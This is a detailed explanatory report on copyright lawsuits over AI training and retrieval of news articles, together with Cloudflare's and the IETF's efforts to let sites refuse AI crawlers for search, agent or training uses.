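A company could also argue that text in a context window isn't legally a copy. US copyright law covers only copies that last more than a "transitory" period. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York ruled that television data held in a buffer for no more than 1.2 seconds did not qualify. This argument looks fairly weak for a retrieved article, which normally stays in the context window at least until the model finishes its answer and may stay for the rest of the conversation. The argument wouldn't apply to a copy that the company also keeps in an index.

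### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

Two judges of the same federal court in San Francisco issued the best-known rulings on training two days apart in June 2025, both in cases about books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative. Scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since the scan replaced the paper copy. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies, even if it later used some of them for training.

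The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not decide whether that would be lawful. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026 and calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The label is a little misleading, because the claims heading for trial were about how Anthropic had obtained the books.

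Thirteen authors brought *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he gave more weight to the fourth factor. Under a theory called market dilution, he reasoned that a model trained on novels might produce so many competing novels that the originals would sell less, even if it never copied a sentence. The authors had offered almost no evidence of this, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that his decision affected only those 13 authors and did not mean that Meta's training was lawful. He did not yet rule on a claim that Meta had passed books on to other people while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

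Alsup had rejected the market dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria replied that a child can't produce countless books in almost no time, as a person with a language model can.

The theory is harder to apply to the Gazette. A model trained on the flood article can't report on next year's flood, because that flood isn't in its training data. An AI product needs retrieval to compete with the Gazette for current news. A newspaper's best evidence of lost readers may therefore come from retrieval, which neither judge considered.

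### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, which ran a legal search engine, lost in the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. A lawyer typed in a question, and the search engine returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright.

Ross had a contractor write about 25,000 memos to teach the system which passages answered which questions. Each memo contained a question and several passages, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. A headnote is an editor's short summary of a point of law in a case. The trial court held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

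The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld that decision on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. It also found that Ross's use was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

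Ross's customers saw only passages from court opinions, which Thomson Reuters did not own. A developer can therefore lose a copyright claim over training even if its product never shows anyone the text it copied. This is a problem for AI companies whose defense rests largely on how rarely their models repeat articles.

The court also pointed out that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it wrote nothing new, so it remains open how the court would treat a chatbot. Only part of the case was on appeal, and Stein doesn't have to follow the Third Circuit because New York is in a different circuit. Still, lawyers expect other AI cases to test the ruling's reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

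Reactions to the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* depended largely on who was reading it. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The two groups have filed briefs on opposite sides of the OpenAI case.

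Mills goes further and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. That reading would help newspapers a great deal, since some already sell licences to AI companies. But Montgomery-Reeves's own summary relies on the fact that the two products compete and serve similar purposes, so other judges could limit the ruling to direct competitors.

### What OpenAI and the publishers say about training

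The news organisations say that OpenAI and Microsoft copied more than 10.8 million of their works. OpenAI replies that the news organisations' own experts found only 6.3 million of these in the training data (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case*).

OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles and almost never repeat them. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or 0.00012 percent. In another test, prompts about 710 randomly chosen works produced more than 68,000 answers and no copying. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and non-public versions of the models. OpenAI says they still obtained only parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each of those.

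These numbers are less reassuring than they look. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with a particular news article, so the rate per conversation will be tiny however much the model has memorised. The 2.6 percent figure amounts to about 280,000 of the 10.8 million works, and a search for exact wording misses close paraphrases. Still, the figures do show that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old newspaper articles for free, which matters for the fourth fair use factor.

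OpenAI also points to the age and content of the articles. Two-thirds of the *Times* works date from before 1981. OpenAI picked out items such as sports results from July 1941 and a list of snowfall totals in Colorado, which have little copyright protection because they are mostly facts.

The publishers answer that training isn't transformative because it has the same purpose as their journalism, delivering news to readers. Citing the *Warhol* decision, they add that the defendants had no good reason to take news in particular. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they say the defendants' own experts admitted that the models did not need news articles to generalise. OpenAI could reply that no single source is essential in a collection of trillions of words, and that every copyright owner could make the same argument.

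According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with browsing, the separate feature that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. OpenAI relies on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and says *Ross* was different. The distinction between pretraining and browsing is technically sound, and it helps OpenAI because the better evidence of lost readers concerns browsing.

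The US government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft on training. The Justice Department told Judge Stein that using copyrighted texts to train generative tools shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. OpenAI later quoted 20 supportive filings, including the government's, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. OpenAI did not mention any of the briefs that support the publishers. Stein has accepted 56 outside briefs and does not have to agree with any of them, including the government's.

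### The paywall and the Bing index

On 17 September 2026 the court made public internal emails and testimony. The publishers say this material includes a message in which an OpenAI researcher told Greg Brockman, the company's president, about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall." They also say Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that AI companies should license paywalled content. PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief* (2026) describes both allegations.

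OpenAI denies getting around paywalls. It says it took articles from Common Crawl, which follows its own robots.txt policy, and used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites. Common Crawl's archive did contain many paid articles, but a researcher would be unlikely to call downloading it a hack. The quoted words alone don't show whether anyone used the method, how often, or what happened to the text.

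The headline *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) quotes the view that breaking through a paywall destroys the defence. The earlier rulings don't go that far. Alsup held Anthropic responsible for its pirated library and still found the training fair, and Meta won even though it had used pirated books. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that the way a developer got its data is part of the question of market harm rather than a separate use, and he accepts that "lawful access" may matter there. A newspaper that sells subscriptions has an obvious argument on that point, because the developer didn't pay to read the articles it took from behind the paywall.

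The publishers also allege that between 2019 and 2022 Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the Bing search index under the code name Project Taxi. Microsoft then allegedly built and ran a crawler for OpenAI, called Project Mango, and told its staff to keep it secret. The amount OpenAI paid and the number of pages crawled are still blacked out in the public version.

If this is true, a newspaper that let Bingbot in so that readers could find it may also have been supplying OpenAI. It had no way to refuse that use and stay in Bing's search results. OpenAI did not publish the name GPTBot until August 2023, so before then publishers could not use robots.txt to ask OpenAI's training crawler, by that name, to stay away.

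### How courts have approached retrieval

The publishers also claim that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed their copyrights by grounding answers in the publishers' articles. In their own motion for summary judgment, the publishers press this claim and the claim about answers only against Microsoft for now, because they have asked the court to sanction OpenAI. Stein may still have to consider OpenAI's browsing feature, since OpenAI's motion covers it.

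In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, compared training with retrieval. It thought that training would often be transformative, but that a developer that used vast amounts of copyrighted work to make competing content might go beyond fair use, especially if it had obtained the work illegally. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the product summarises or abridges the retrieved works, such as news articles, instead of just giving links. The Office released the report as a pre-publication version, and courts are free to disagree with it.

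The flood article shows the reason for treating training and retrieval differently. In training it is one document among billions, whereas a retrieval system picks it because someone has asked about this flood. The system then uses the article to tell them what happened, which is also why the Gazette published it.

The documents unsealed in September contain some evidence about the effect on readers. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so. Microsoft found that click-through rates for the *Times* and *Daily News* sites were 83 to 93 percent lower in its Copilot chatbot than in Bing.

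The publishers chose which emails to quote, and the Copilot figures do not come from an experiment. People may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a search engine, and some would never have visited the newspaper's website anyway. But the figures are Microsoft's own, so it would be hard for Microsoft to dismiss them, and they agree in direction with the randomised study of Google's AI Overviews.

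The Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). Wikimedia has its own interest in this distinction. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text if they give credit and share the result on the same terms, and Wikimedia would lose the benefit of those conditions if retrieval needed no licence.

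*Advance Local v. Cohere* has produced the most useful ruling so far on AI summaries of news. Advance Local and 13 other publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in February 2025. They objected to how it trained its AI and to answers that they said copied their articles or summarised them closely enough to replace them. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that the summaries contained only facts.

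In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claims over Cohere's summaries. She held that a jury could find the summaries the publishers gave as examples too similar to the original articles, because they followed the articles' structure and style as well as their facts. She had not yet considered fair use, and the publishers still have to prove their claims. In mid-2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence. A magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their newsroom policies on AI, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

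A month before McMahon's ruling, Stein had let book authors proceed with a similar claim over ChatGPT's summaries of novels such as George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Novelists have an advantage over newspapers here because they invented the events that the chatbot summarises.

*Dow Jones v. Perplexity* is more purely about retrieval. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* sued in October 2024. Their complaint separates the copying of articles into Perplexity's index from the answers Perplexity writes with them, and it quotes the company's invitation to users to "skip the links". In August 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California. That decision was about whether the New York court could hear the case and did not address fair use.

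### Facts, links and short extracts

AI companies have a good answer to part of the complaint about retrieval, because copyright doesn't protect facts. Experts told Law360 that news organisations must show either that chatbots use their prose and not just their facts, or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism (*News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*).

Suppose the flood article begins, "The river took Mill Street one doorstep at a time." ChatGPT can report that 60 houses are under water and the bridge is shut, because those are facts. If it repeats the opening sentence, it copies the Gazette's expression, although one sentence might be fair use. An answer that retells the whole article in the same order, with the same quotations and details, could infringe even if it changes most of the words.

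The defence is weaker for the copy in the context window, because the system may have to copy the entire article, including that first sentence, to find the number of houses. *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) offers some support for allowing this. The Ninth Circuit held that a company could copy a whole computer program to get at the parts that copyright did not protect, if it had a legitimate reason to do so and no other way to reach them. But Accolade used what it learned to make its own games, while an AI service uses the article to answer a question that the article already answers.

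Companies can also argue that an AI answer with links resembles a page of search results. Courts accepted search engines' thumbnails and extracts because they helped people find the originals. The comparison is fairly good for an answer that gives one sentence from each of five newspapers with prominent links, but poor for a 300-word account of a single article with a small link at the end. The number of people who click through to the sources should help a court distinguish these cases, which is why both sides care so much about traffic data.

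### Is robots.txt a lock?

Ziff Davis also accused OpenAI of ignoring its robots.txt files. It made this claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical protection. Reddit and Google are using the same rule against SerpApi. Publishers favor this claim partly because the law sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing.

Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025. Section 1201 protects only a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, and he compared robots.txt to a keep-off-the-grass sign. A program needs no password, key or special process to open a page that robots.txt disallows. Under the robots.txt standard, too, the file does not control access.

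If other judges agree with Stein, a crawler does not break section 1201 merely by fetching the Gazette's flood article against the newspaper's instructions. A login page or a paywall enforced by the server would support a section 1201 claim much better. A firewall that recognises crawlers falls somewhere in between, and Stein did not have to rule on one. Canadian news publishers included claims about bypassing technical protection in an October 2026 suit against Anthropic, according to Mills, so another court may soon consider the question.

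Ziff Davis kept its ordinary copyright claims after the ruling, and a site's robots.txt instructions may still matter to whether it consented to copying. OpenAI and Microsoft say the publishers gave them an implied licence. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing.

In *Field v. Google*, a site owner who knowingly left out a tag lost partly because the court treated the omission as permission. If judges extend that reasoning to AI crawlers, a missing line in robots.txt could count against the Gazette, even though adding it would not have blocked access. Extending it to copying before 2023 seems doubtful, since a publisher can hardly have agreed to a use it knew nothing about.

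### Like Company v. Google and GEMA v. OpenAI

The EU has no general fair use rule. Its law lists specific exceptions to publishers' rights, including one for text and data mining that lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. Press publishers have a separate right over the online use of their articles, which does not cover links or very short extracts.

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, relied on that right when it sued Google over Gemini. In one example, a user asked the chatbot to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

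Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the court not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. According to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he added that the data-mining exception generally allows training, in case the judges want to answer the questions anyway.

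In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) is stricter about retrieval than about training. He classes retrieval, but not training, as an online use of a press publication. Whether retrieval infringes the publisher's right to control copying would depend on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, and on whether the answer only reports facts or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible for infringing answers if they were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective steps to prevent them.

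Under this test, Gemini could tell people how many houses had flooded in Ostermere but could not routinely give them a rewritten version of the Gazette's article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) raises the question of whether Like Company's own claim would pass. The Hungarian court will have to decide that after the Court of Justice gives its judgment. The Court of Justice is still deliberating and doesn't have to follow Szpunar.

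In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The criticism matters because a right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that can't afford to use it. The UK's competition regulator ordered Google to offer an opt-out for much the same reason.

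A German court has been less favourable to AI developers on training. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT could repeat in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that the model had memorised the lyrics and its parameters therefore contained copies of them. The court found that the data-mining exception did not apply because it allows copying for analysis but not the lasting storage of a work inside a model. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was still open to appeal.

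A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. It held that a model that stores no pictures is not itself an infringing copy. The two decisions may differ partly because of the evidence. GEMA could show the court song lyrics that the model had reproduced almost word for word. The Gazette probably couldn't show the same for its flood article, so the Munich ruling would help it little.

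### How the name changes the argument

When one stored copy serves several purposes, each side in a lawsuit describes it by the purpose that helps its case. Suppose Microsoft keeps a copy of a publisher's page that Bingbot fetched. If Microsoft describes the copy as part of a search index, it can rely on 20 years of decisions that allowed search engines to copy pages to point to them. If the same copy supplies text for a Copilot answer, the publishers will call that grounding and ask how many readers still clicked through to the page. If Microsoft passes the copy to a developer as training data, the developer will argue that the model only learned from it and cite *Bartz*.

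Ross's product was a search engine, but that did not protect the company. Ross had used the headnotes to train a rival to the service they came from, rather than to help lawyers find them, and the judges focused on that use instead of the type of product. Google or Microsoft could face a similar argument if they called an AI answer a search result.

People also disagree about whether fetching the page is a separate act that needs its own justification. The publishers want the court to hold OpenAI liable for acquiring the articles, whatever it did with them later. Wikimedia argues that copying a page from a website should not count as a "use" under copyright law. Alsup took a position between these in *Bartz*, where he judged the permanent library separately from the training. Fetching the flood article and doing nothing with it would not infringe the Gazette's copyright on Wikimedia's view,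 but could on the publishers' view.

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce internal documents that show what it did with a copy. The publishers based their allegations about the Bing index on documents obtained this way. A small newspaper that can't afford to sue can consult only its own server log.

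## Cloudflare's search, agent and training categories

Many sites rely on Cloudflare to refuse requests from AI companies' crawlers. More than 20 percent of the web uses its network, according to Weiss and colleagues. In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced its single switch for blocking AI bots with separate controls for search, agents and training. Its definitions of those three categories now affect which crawlers can reach a large part of the web.

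### How Cloudflare refuses a request

Suppose the Ostermere Gazette signs up for Cloudflare. Its editors change the newspaper's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of host names, to point to Cloudflare's machines instead of the Gazette's server. Every request then reaches Cloudflare first, and Cloudflare can reply with a stored copy of the page, pass the request on to the Gazette or refuse it. This means Cloudflare can block a crawler that ignores robots.txt. Refused requests never reach the Gazette's server, so they appear in Cloudflare's dashboard but not in the Gazette's own log.

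Cloudflare has let sites block AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2024) described the tool as useful but blunt, since some sites wanted to admit crawlers under a licensing deal or in the hope that chatbots would cite them. A year later, Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers by default on new domains.

Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* says the switch did not cover bots used for both training and search. A site that had turned it on was therefore still sending its pages to Googlebot, and Google could use those copies for training unless the site had separately refused.

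### Three definitions and five crawlers

*Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, set out Cloudflare's new categories on 1 July 2026. "Search" means collecting or indexing content to answer questions about it later. "Agent" means automated activity on a person's behalf, usually in real time, such as fetching a page for a chatbot or operating a browser. "Training" means taking content to train or fine-tune a model. Cloudflare also tracks eight other kinds of behaviour, including price scraping and checking advertisements, and a single bot can have several behaviours.

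Five familiar crawlers and fetchers fit the categories like this:

| Program | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | It builds an index for ChatGPT in advance |
| ChatGPT-User | Agent | It requests a page because of a person's question |
| GPTBot | Training | OpenAI may train models on its copies |
| CCBot | Training | Developers train models on Common Crawl's archive |
| Googlebot | Search and training | Google uses its copies for both |

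CCBot fits awkwardly in the training category because Common Crawl doesn't train models, and neither do some users of its archive. But Cloudflare disallows CCBot in the robots.txt file it writes for sites that refuse training.

Cloudflare splits retrieval for AI answers between two categories. It classifies the crawling as "search" if a company indexes the flood article in advance and writes answers from the index, and as "agent" if the company fetches the article after someone asks about the flood. An editor who allows search but blocks agent and training may therefore still find the Gazette's reporting in AI answers.

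### What Cloudflare planned for 15 September

Lee and Becker announced two changes for 15 September. On new domains, Cloudflare would block training and agent bots by default on pages with advertisements but still allow search. They reasoned that an advertisement shows the site's owner wants a person to see the page. Cloudflare also planned to move existing free customers to these defaults if they had not changed their settings, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*.

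The other change closed the gap in the old switch by having Cloudflare block a crawler with several uses if a site blocked any one of them. The company named Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot as examples. It wanted their operators to run separate crawlers for search, agents and training, which would let a site see why each one was visiting. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, Cloudflare said it hoped the new defaults would encourage this separation.

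Cloudflare changed both plans before the deadline. In August, Lee announced in *Say it once* that new customers would start with no blocks, except that those who said they made money from advertising would start with a setting that refused training but kept them in search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that Cloudflare also dropped its plan to block Googlebot at sites that had already chosen to block training. It turned those sites' existing blocks into a robots.txt rule against training. The stricter treatment of mixed-use crawlers now applies only if a site chooses it.

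### Googlebot at a site that blocks training

Since 15 September, the training control has had four settings. The search and agent controls have three each, without the "Disallow" option.

| Training setting | GPTBot | Googlebot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Can fetch pages | Can fetch pages |
| Disallow AI Training | Cloudflare refuses it | Can fetch pages, but robots.txt asks Google not to train on them |
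| Block on pages with ads | Cloudflare refuses it on those pages | Cloudflare refuses it on those pages |
| Block | Cloudflare refuses it | Cloudflare refuses it |

Suppose the Gazette allows search but chooses "Block" for training. Googlebot returns on 13 November to check the flood article. Cloudflare recognises it as a crawler that Google uses for both search and training. The training block therefore applies, and Cloudflare refuses the request even though the Gazette allows search.

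Google then can't read the correction from 40 houses to 60. It may keep the old version in its index for a while, but it normally drops pages that keep returning such errors. The Gazette would lose its ordinary search listings because it objected to training. The "Block on pages with ads" setting would be only slightly milder for a newspaper that runs ads on nearly every article.

Rijo reports that 17 percent of sites on Cloudflare refuse AI training, but under 1 percent refuse search. If Cloudflare had kept to its July plan, many of those 17 percent could have disappeared from Google without their owners intending it.

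### How Google, Apple and Microsoft respond to "Disallow AI Training"

The "Disallow AI Training" setting lets a site refuse training without losing its search listings. Cloudflare blocks crawlers used only for training, such as GPTBot, and adds a rule to robots.txt for the mixed-use crawlers, which can still fetch pages.

A mixed-use crawler needs Cloudflare's "Accountable" label to benefit from this exception. In August, Lee listed four conditions for the label. The operator must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt and let sites opt out of AI summaries. It must also show site owners which of their pages were available for training, along with figures on their search results. Finally, it must show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a shared model with Apple, Google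 and Microsoft.

*Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs through the control tokens Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended. Google-Extended also covers grounding in Gemini.

Microsoft got the label before it was ready to follow the robots.txt rule, which it will start doing on 1 February 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Until then, a site that wants to refuse Microsoft's AI training has to use Microsoft's older NoArchive or NoCache tags, because Cloudflare's setting alone would not prevent training on Bingbot's copies.

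The new setting therefore gives the Gazette firm control over GPTBot, but the Gazette has to trust Google with the pages Googlebot copies, because Cloudflare can't see how Google uses them.

Cloudflare's robots.txt rules can also conflict with a site's own. Lee says Cloudflare adds its rules above a site's existing ones. The Gazette's file already had a GPTBot group with the line "Allow: /news/weather/". If Cloudflare adds another GPTBot group barring the whole site, GPTBot should combine the two under the robots.txt standard. The Gazette's longer Allow rule takes precedence for the tide table, so robots.txt permits the fetch even though Cloudflare would refuse the request. Lee warns that some crawlers treat such disagreements as a reason to ignore a site's preferences.

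### Content Signals

Cloudflare has another way to state preferences in robots.txt, which addresses uses instead of crawler names. It launched Content Signals in September 2025, when more than 3.8 million domains were using its managed robots.txt service to refuse training, according to Cloudflare (2025). A current version looks like this:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
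Allow: /
```

The first two signals allow search and disallow training. A third, ai-input, covers using a page's text in AI answers. A site that omits it, as here, expresses no preference. The newest signal, "use", describes how much a bot may keep and share. Its values are "immediate" (store and reuse nothing), "reference" (index, quote an extract and link back) and "full" (summarise and reproduce).

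"Search" has a narrower meaning in the signal than in Cloudflare's dashboard. According to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews*, the signal covers traditional search, with links and short extracts. In the dashboard, search also includes indexing pages for AI answers, so an editor who allows "search" in both places could be agreeing to different things.

Content Signals don't block anything, and Search Engine Land reported at launch that it was unclear whether Google would comply. They may still have legal value, because the managed file describes its restrictions as a formal reservation of rights under the EU's data-mining exception.

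### What share of crawling is for training?

Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026 and mixed-use crawlers for over 36 percent, among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify. If these groups don't overlap, all other crawlers, including those used only for search or agents, made up at most 12 percent of requests.

Weiss and colleagues put training at 22 percent in spring 2025. But in August 2025 Cloudflare had reported that training made up nearly 80 percent of AI crawling over the previous 12 months, which included that spring. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Cloudflare's August figure covered only AI bots, while the 22 percent is a share of a total that also includes search engines' crawlers, above all Googlebot.

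Figures for individual crawlers show how much this matters. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler List Q3 2026*, which uses Cloudflare's data, gives shares of traffic for the third quarter of 2025. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Meta-ExternalAgent together made 30.8 percent of requests, while Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot made 55.6 percent. If those first three were the only training crawlers, training's share could be any of these:

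| How Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot are counted | Training's share |
|---|---|
| As a separate mixed-use group | 31% |
| Not at all | 69% |
| As training crawlers | 86% |

Labeling a single crawler differently can change the category totals a great deal, even though the requests are the same. TechnologyChecker lists Googlebot as a search crawler, while Cloudflare counts it as mixed-use, and Googlebot made 23.8 percent of requests in the third quarter of 2026.

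Training does seem to have grown, since the same three training crawlers made 36.8 percent of requests in the second quarter of 2026, up from 30.8 percent three quarters earlier. This rise is much smaller than the one from 22 to 52 percent, though the periods differ and other training crawlers may have grown faster. None of these percentages measures how much text companies used for training, because a request from a mixed-use crawler could lead to a search listing, training, both or neither.

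### Charging crawlers

Sites can also charge crawlers through pay per crawl, which Cloudflare introduced in July 2025. When a crawler requests the flood article, Cloudflare returns status code 402 (payment required) and the Gazette's price. The crawler can accept by requesting the page again with the price in a header. Cloudflare then sends the article, charges the crawler's operator and passes the money on to the Gazette.

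The payments could be small. At a tenth of a cent per page, 12,000 requests in a month would earn the Gazette $12. A charge per crawl also has little to do with what the copy is worth. A company might pay once for an article and use it in thousands of answers, or pay for an article it never uses.

A group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. A site using RSL adds a line to robots.txt pointing to a file of machine-readable licence terms. The terms can require payment for each crawl or each time a model uses the work in an answer. The second option fits retrieval better, but the publisher would depend on the AI company to count the answers. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium were among RSL's first supporters, but no major AI company had agreed to pay under it when it launched.

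Chowdhury's terms.txt proposal includes a signed statement of purpose with each request, so it could support different terms for different uses. The Gazette might admit a crawler for free for search but require a contract for training. If the crawler's company then trained on a page it had requested for search, the signed statement would be useful evidence that it had broken its word, but the Gazette would first have to find out about the training.

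Evidence of payment is much stronger for negotiated licences than for charges per crawl. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They give no figure for payments per crawl, and they concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace lost revenue. Cloudflare seems to have moved from charging per crawl to paying per answer, based on earlier PPC Land coverage linked in Rijo's September article. In July 2026 Cloudflare also announced a tool for charging chosen visitors, human or automated, for pages and datasets, according to *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*.

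### Cloudflare's interests and its critics

Cloudflare earns money from the problem it describes, because it sells bot management and payment tools that depend on sites willing to refuse crawlers and AI companies willing to pay. It has customers on both sides, including nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies, according to Weiss and colleagues. That gives it some reason not to be too hard on either side, but also makes its figures difficult for others to check.

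Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. A verified bot can lose that status by ignoring a site's preferences. Lee and Becker call this risk "a deterrent with teeth" because so many sites use Cloudflare. In October the company began checking continuously whether verified bots obey robots.txt and requests to slow down, according to Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026). This improves on a one-time check, but Cloudflare still writes the rules and judges compliance.

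Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product, and it can point to Google-Extended and its Search Console setting as evidence that a site can refuse AI uses without a second crawler. Cloudflare objects that a mixed-use crawler gives Google access to about twice as much information as leading AI companies have, because sites can't realistically block Googlebot. Cloudflare wants to end mixed-use crawling by mid-2027. Its "Accountable" label makes that less likely, since it lets Google, Apple and Microsoft keep their mixed-use crawlers and still reach sites that refuse training.

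Other critics object to the categories themselves. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, argues that three settings can't express a policy for individual crawlers. If the Gazette licensed its archive to Anthropic, for example, it might want to admit ClaudeBot and refuse GPTBot, but the training setting treats them alike. Lee answers that such a site can turn off the automatic robots.txt rules and write its own. According to its *Changelog*, Cloudflare has since added separate controls for the most popular personal agents, but these don't cover training crawlers.

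Advocates of an open web worry more about who makes the decisions. A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press objected that one-click blocking made Cloudflare "a central arbiter" of information online, and called for open, community-led standards instead. Sites choose to use Cloudflare and can change its settings, so the company doesn't control them as a regulator would. But many small sites never change the default settings, so Cloudflare could block a new search engine it hasn't verified from thousands of sites whose owners have never heard of that search engine.

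## The shared training opt-out and the effort to define search

Cloudflare wrote its definitions of search, agents and training itself. Since early 2025 the IETF has been trying to agree on definitions that any site or company could use. In October 2026, before the IETF's AI Preferences working group had finished, four of the largest AI companies said they would honour a shared opt-out from training based on one of the group's drafts. The group is further from agreeing on its draft definition of search, and it disagrees most about retrieval.

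### Naming uses instead of crawlers

A robots.txt rule applies to a crawler by name, so a site owner has to know which crawlers exist and what each is for. Steinacker-Olsztyn's team looked for 63 crawler names in its study of news sites. If a new AI company launches a crawler, the Ostermere Gazette's rules for GPTBot and ClaudeBot won't apply to it. The editors could bar unknown crawlers through the wildcard group, but that would also keep out a new search engine.

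A rule that names a use would apply to every company that chose to follow it, including new ones. It would also let a company crawl the Gazette once and then sort the copies by what the paper allows, though the Gazette would still have to trust the company to do the sorting. Crawling once suits Google, which doesn't want to run a second crawler.

The group was due to finish in August 2025 but moved the deadline to August 2026, according to IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. IETF's *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025), a set of slides for an October 2025 meeting, reported that the final review of the group's drafts had failed. The chairs thought agreement on a training preference was possible but saw little consensus on AI answers.

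### Three draft definitions

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines three categories of use. The September 2026 draft includes a warning that it does not reflect the group's consensus.

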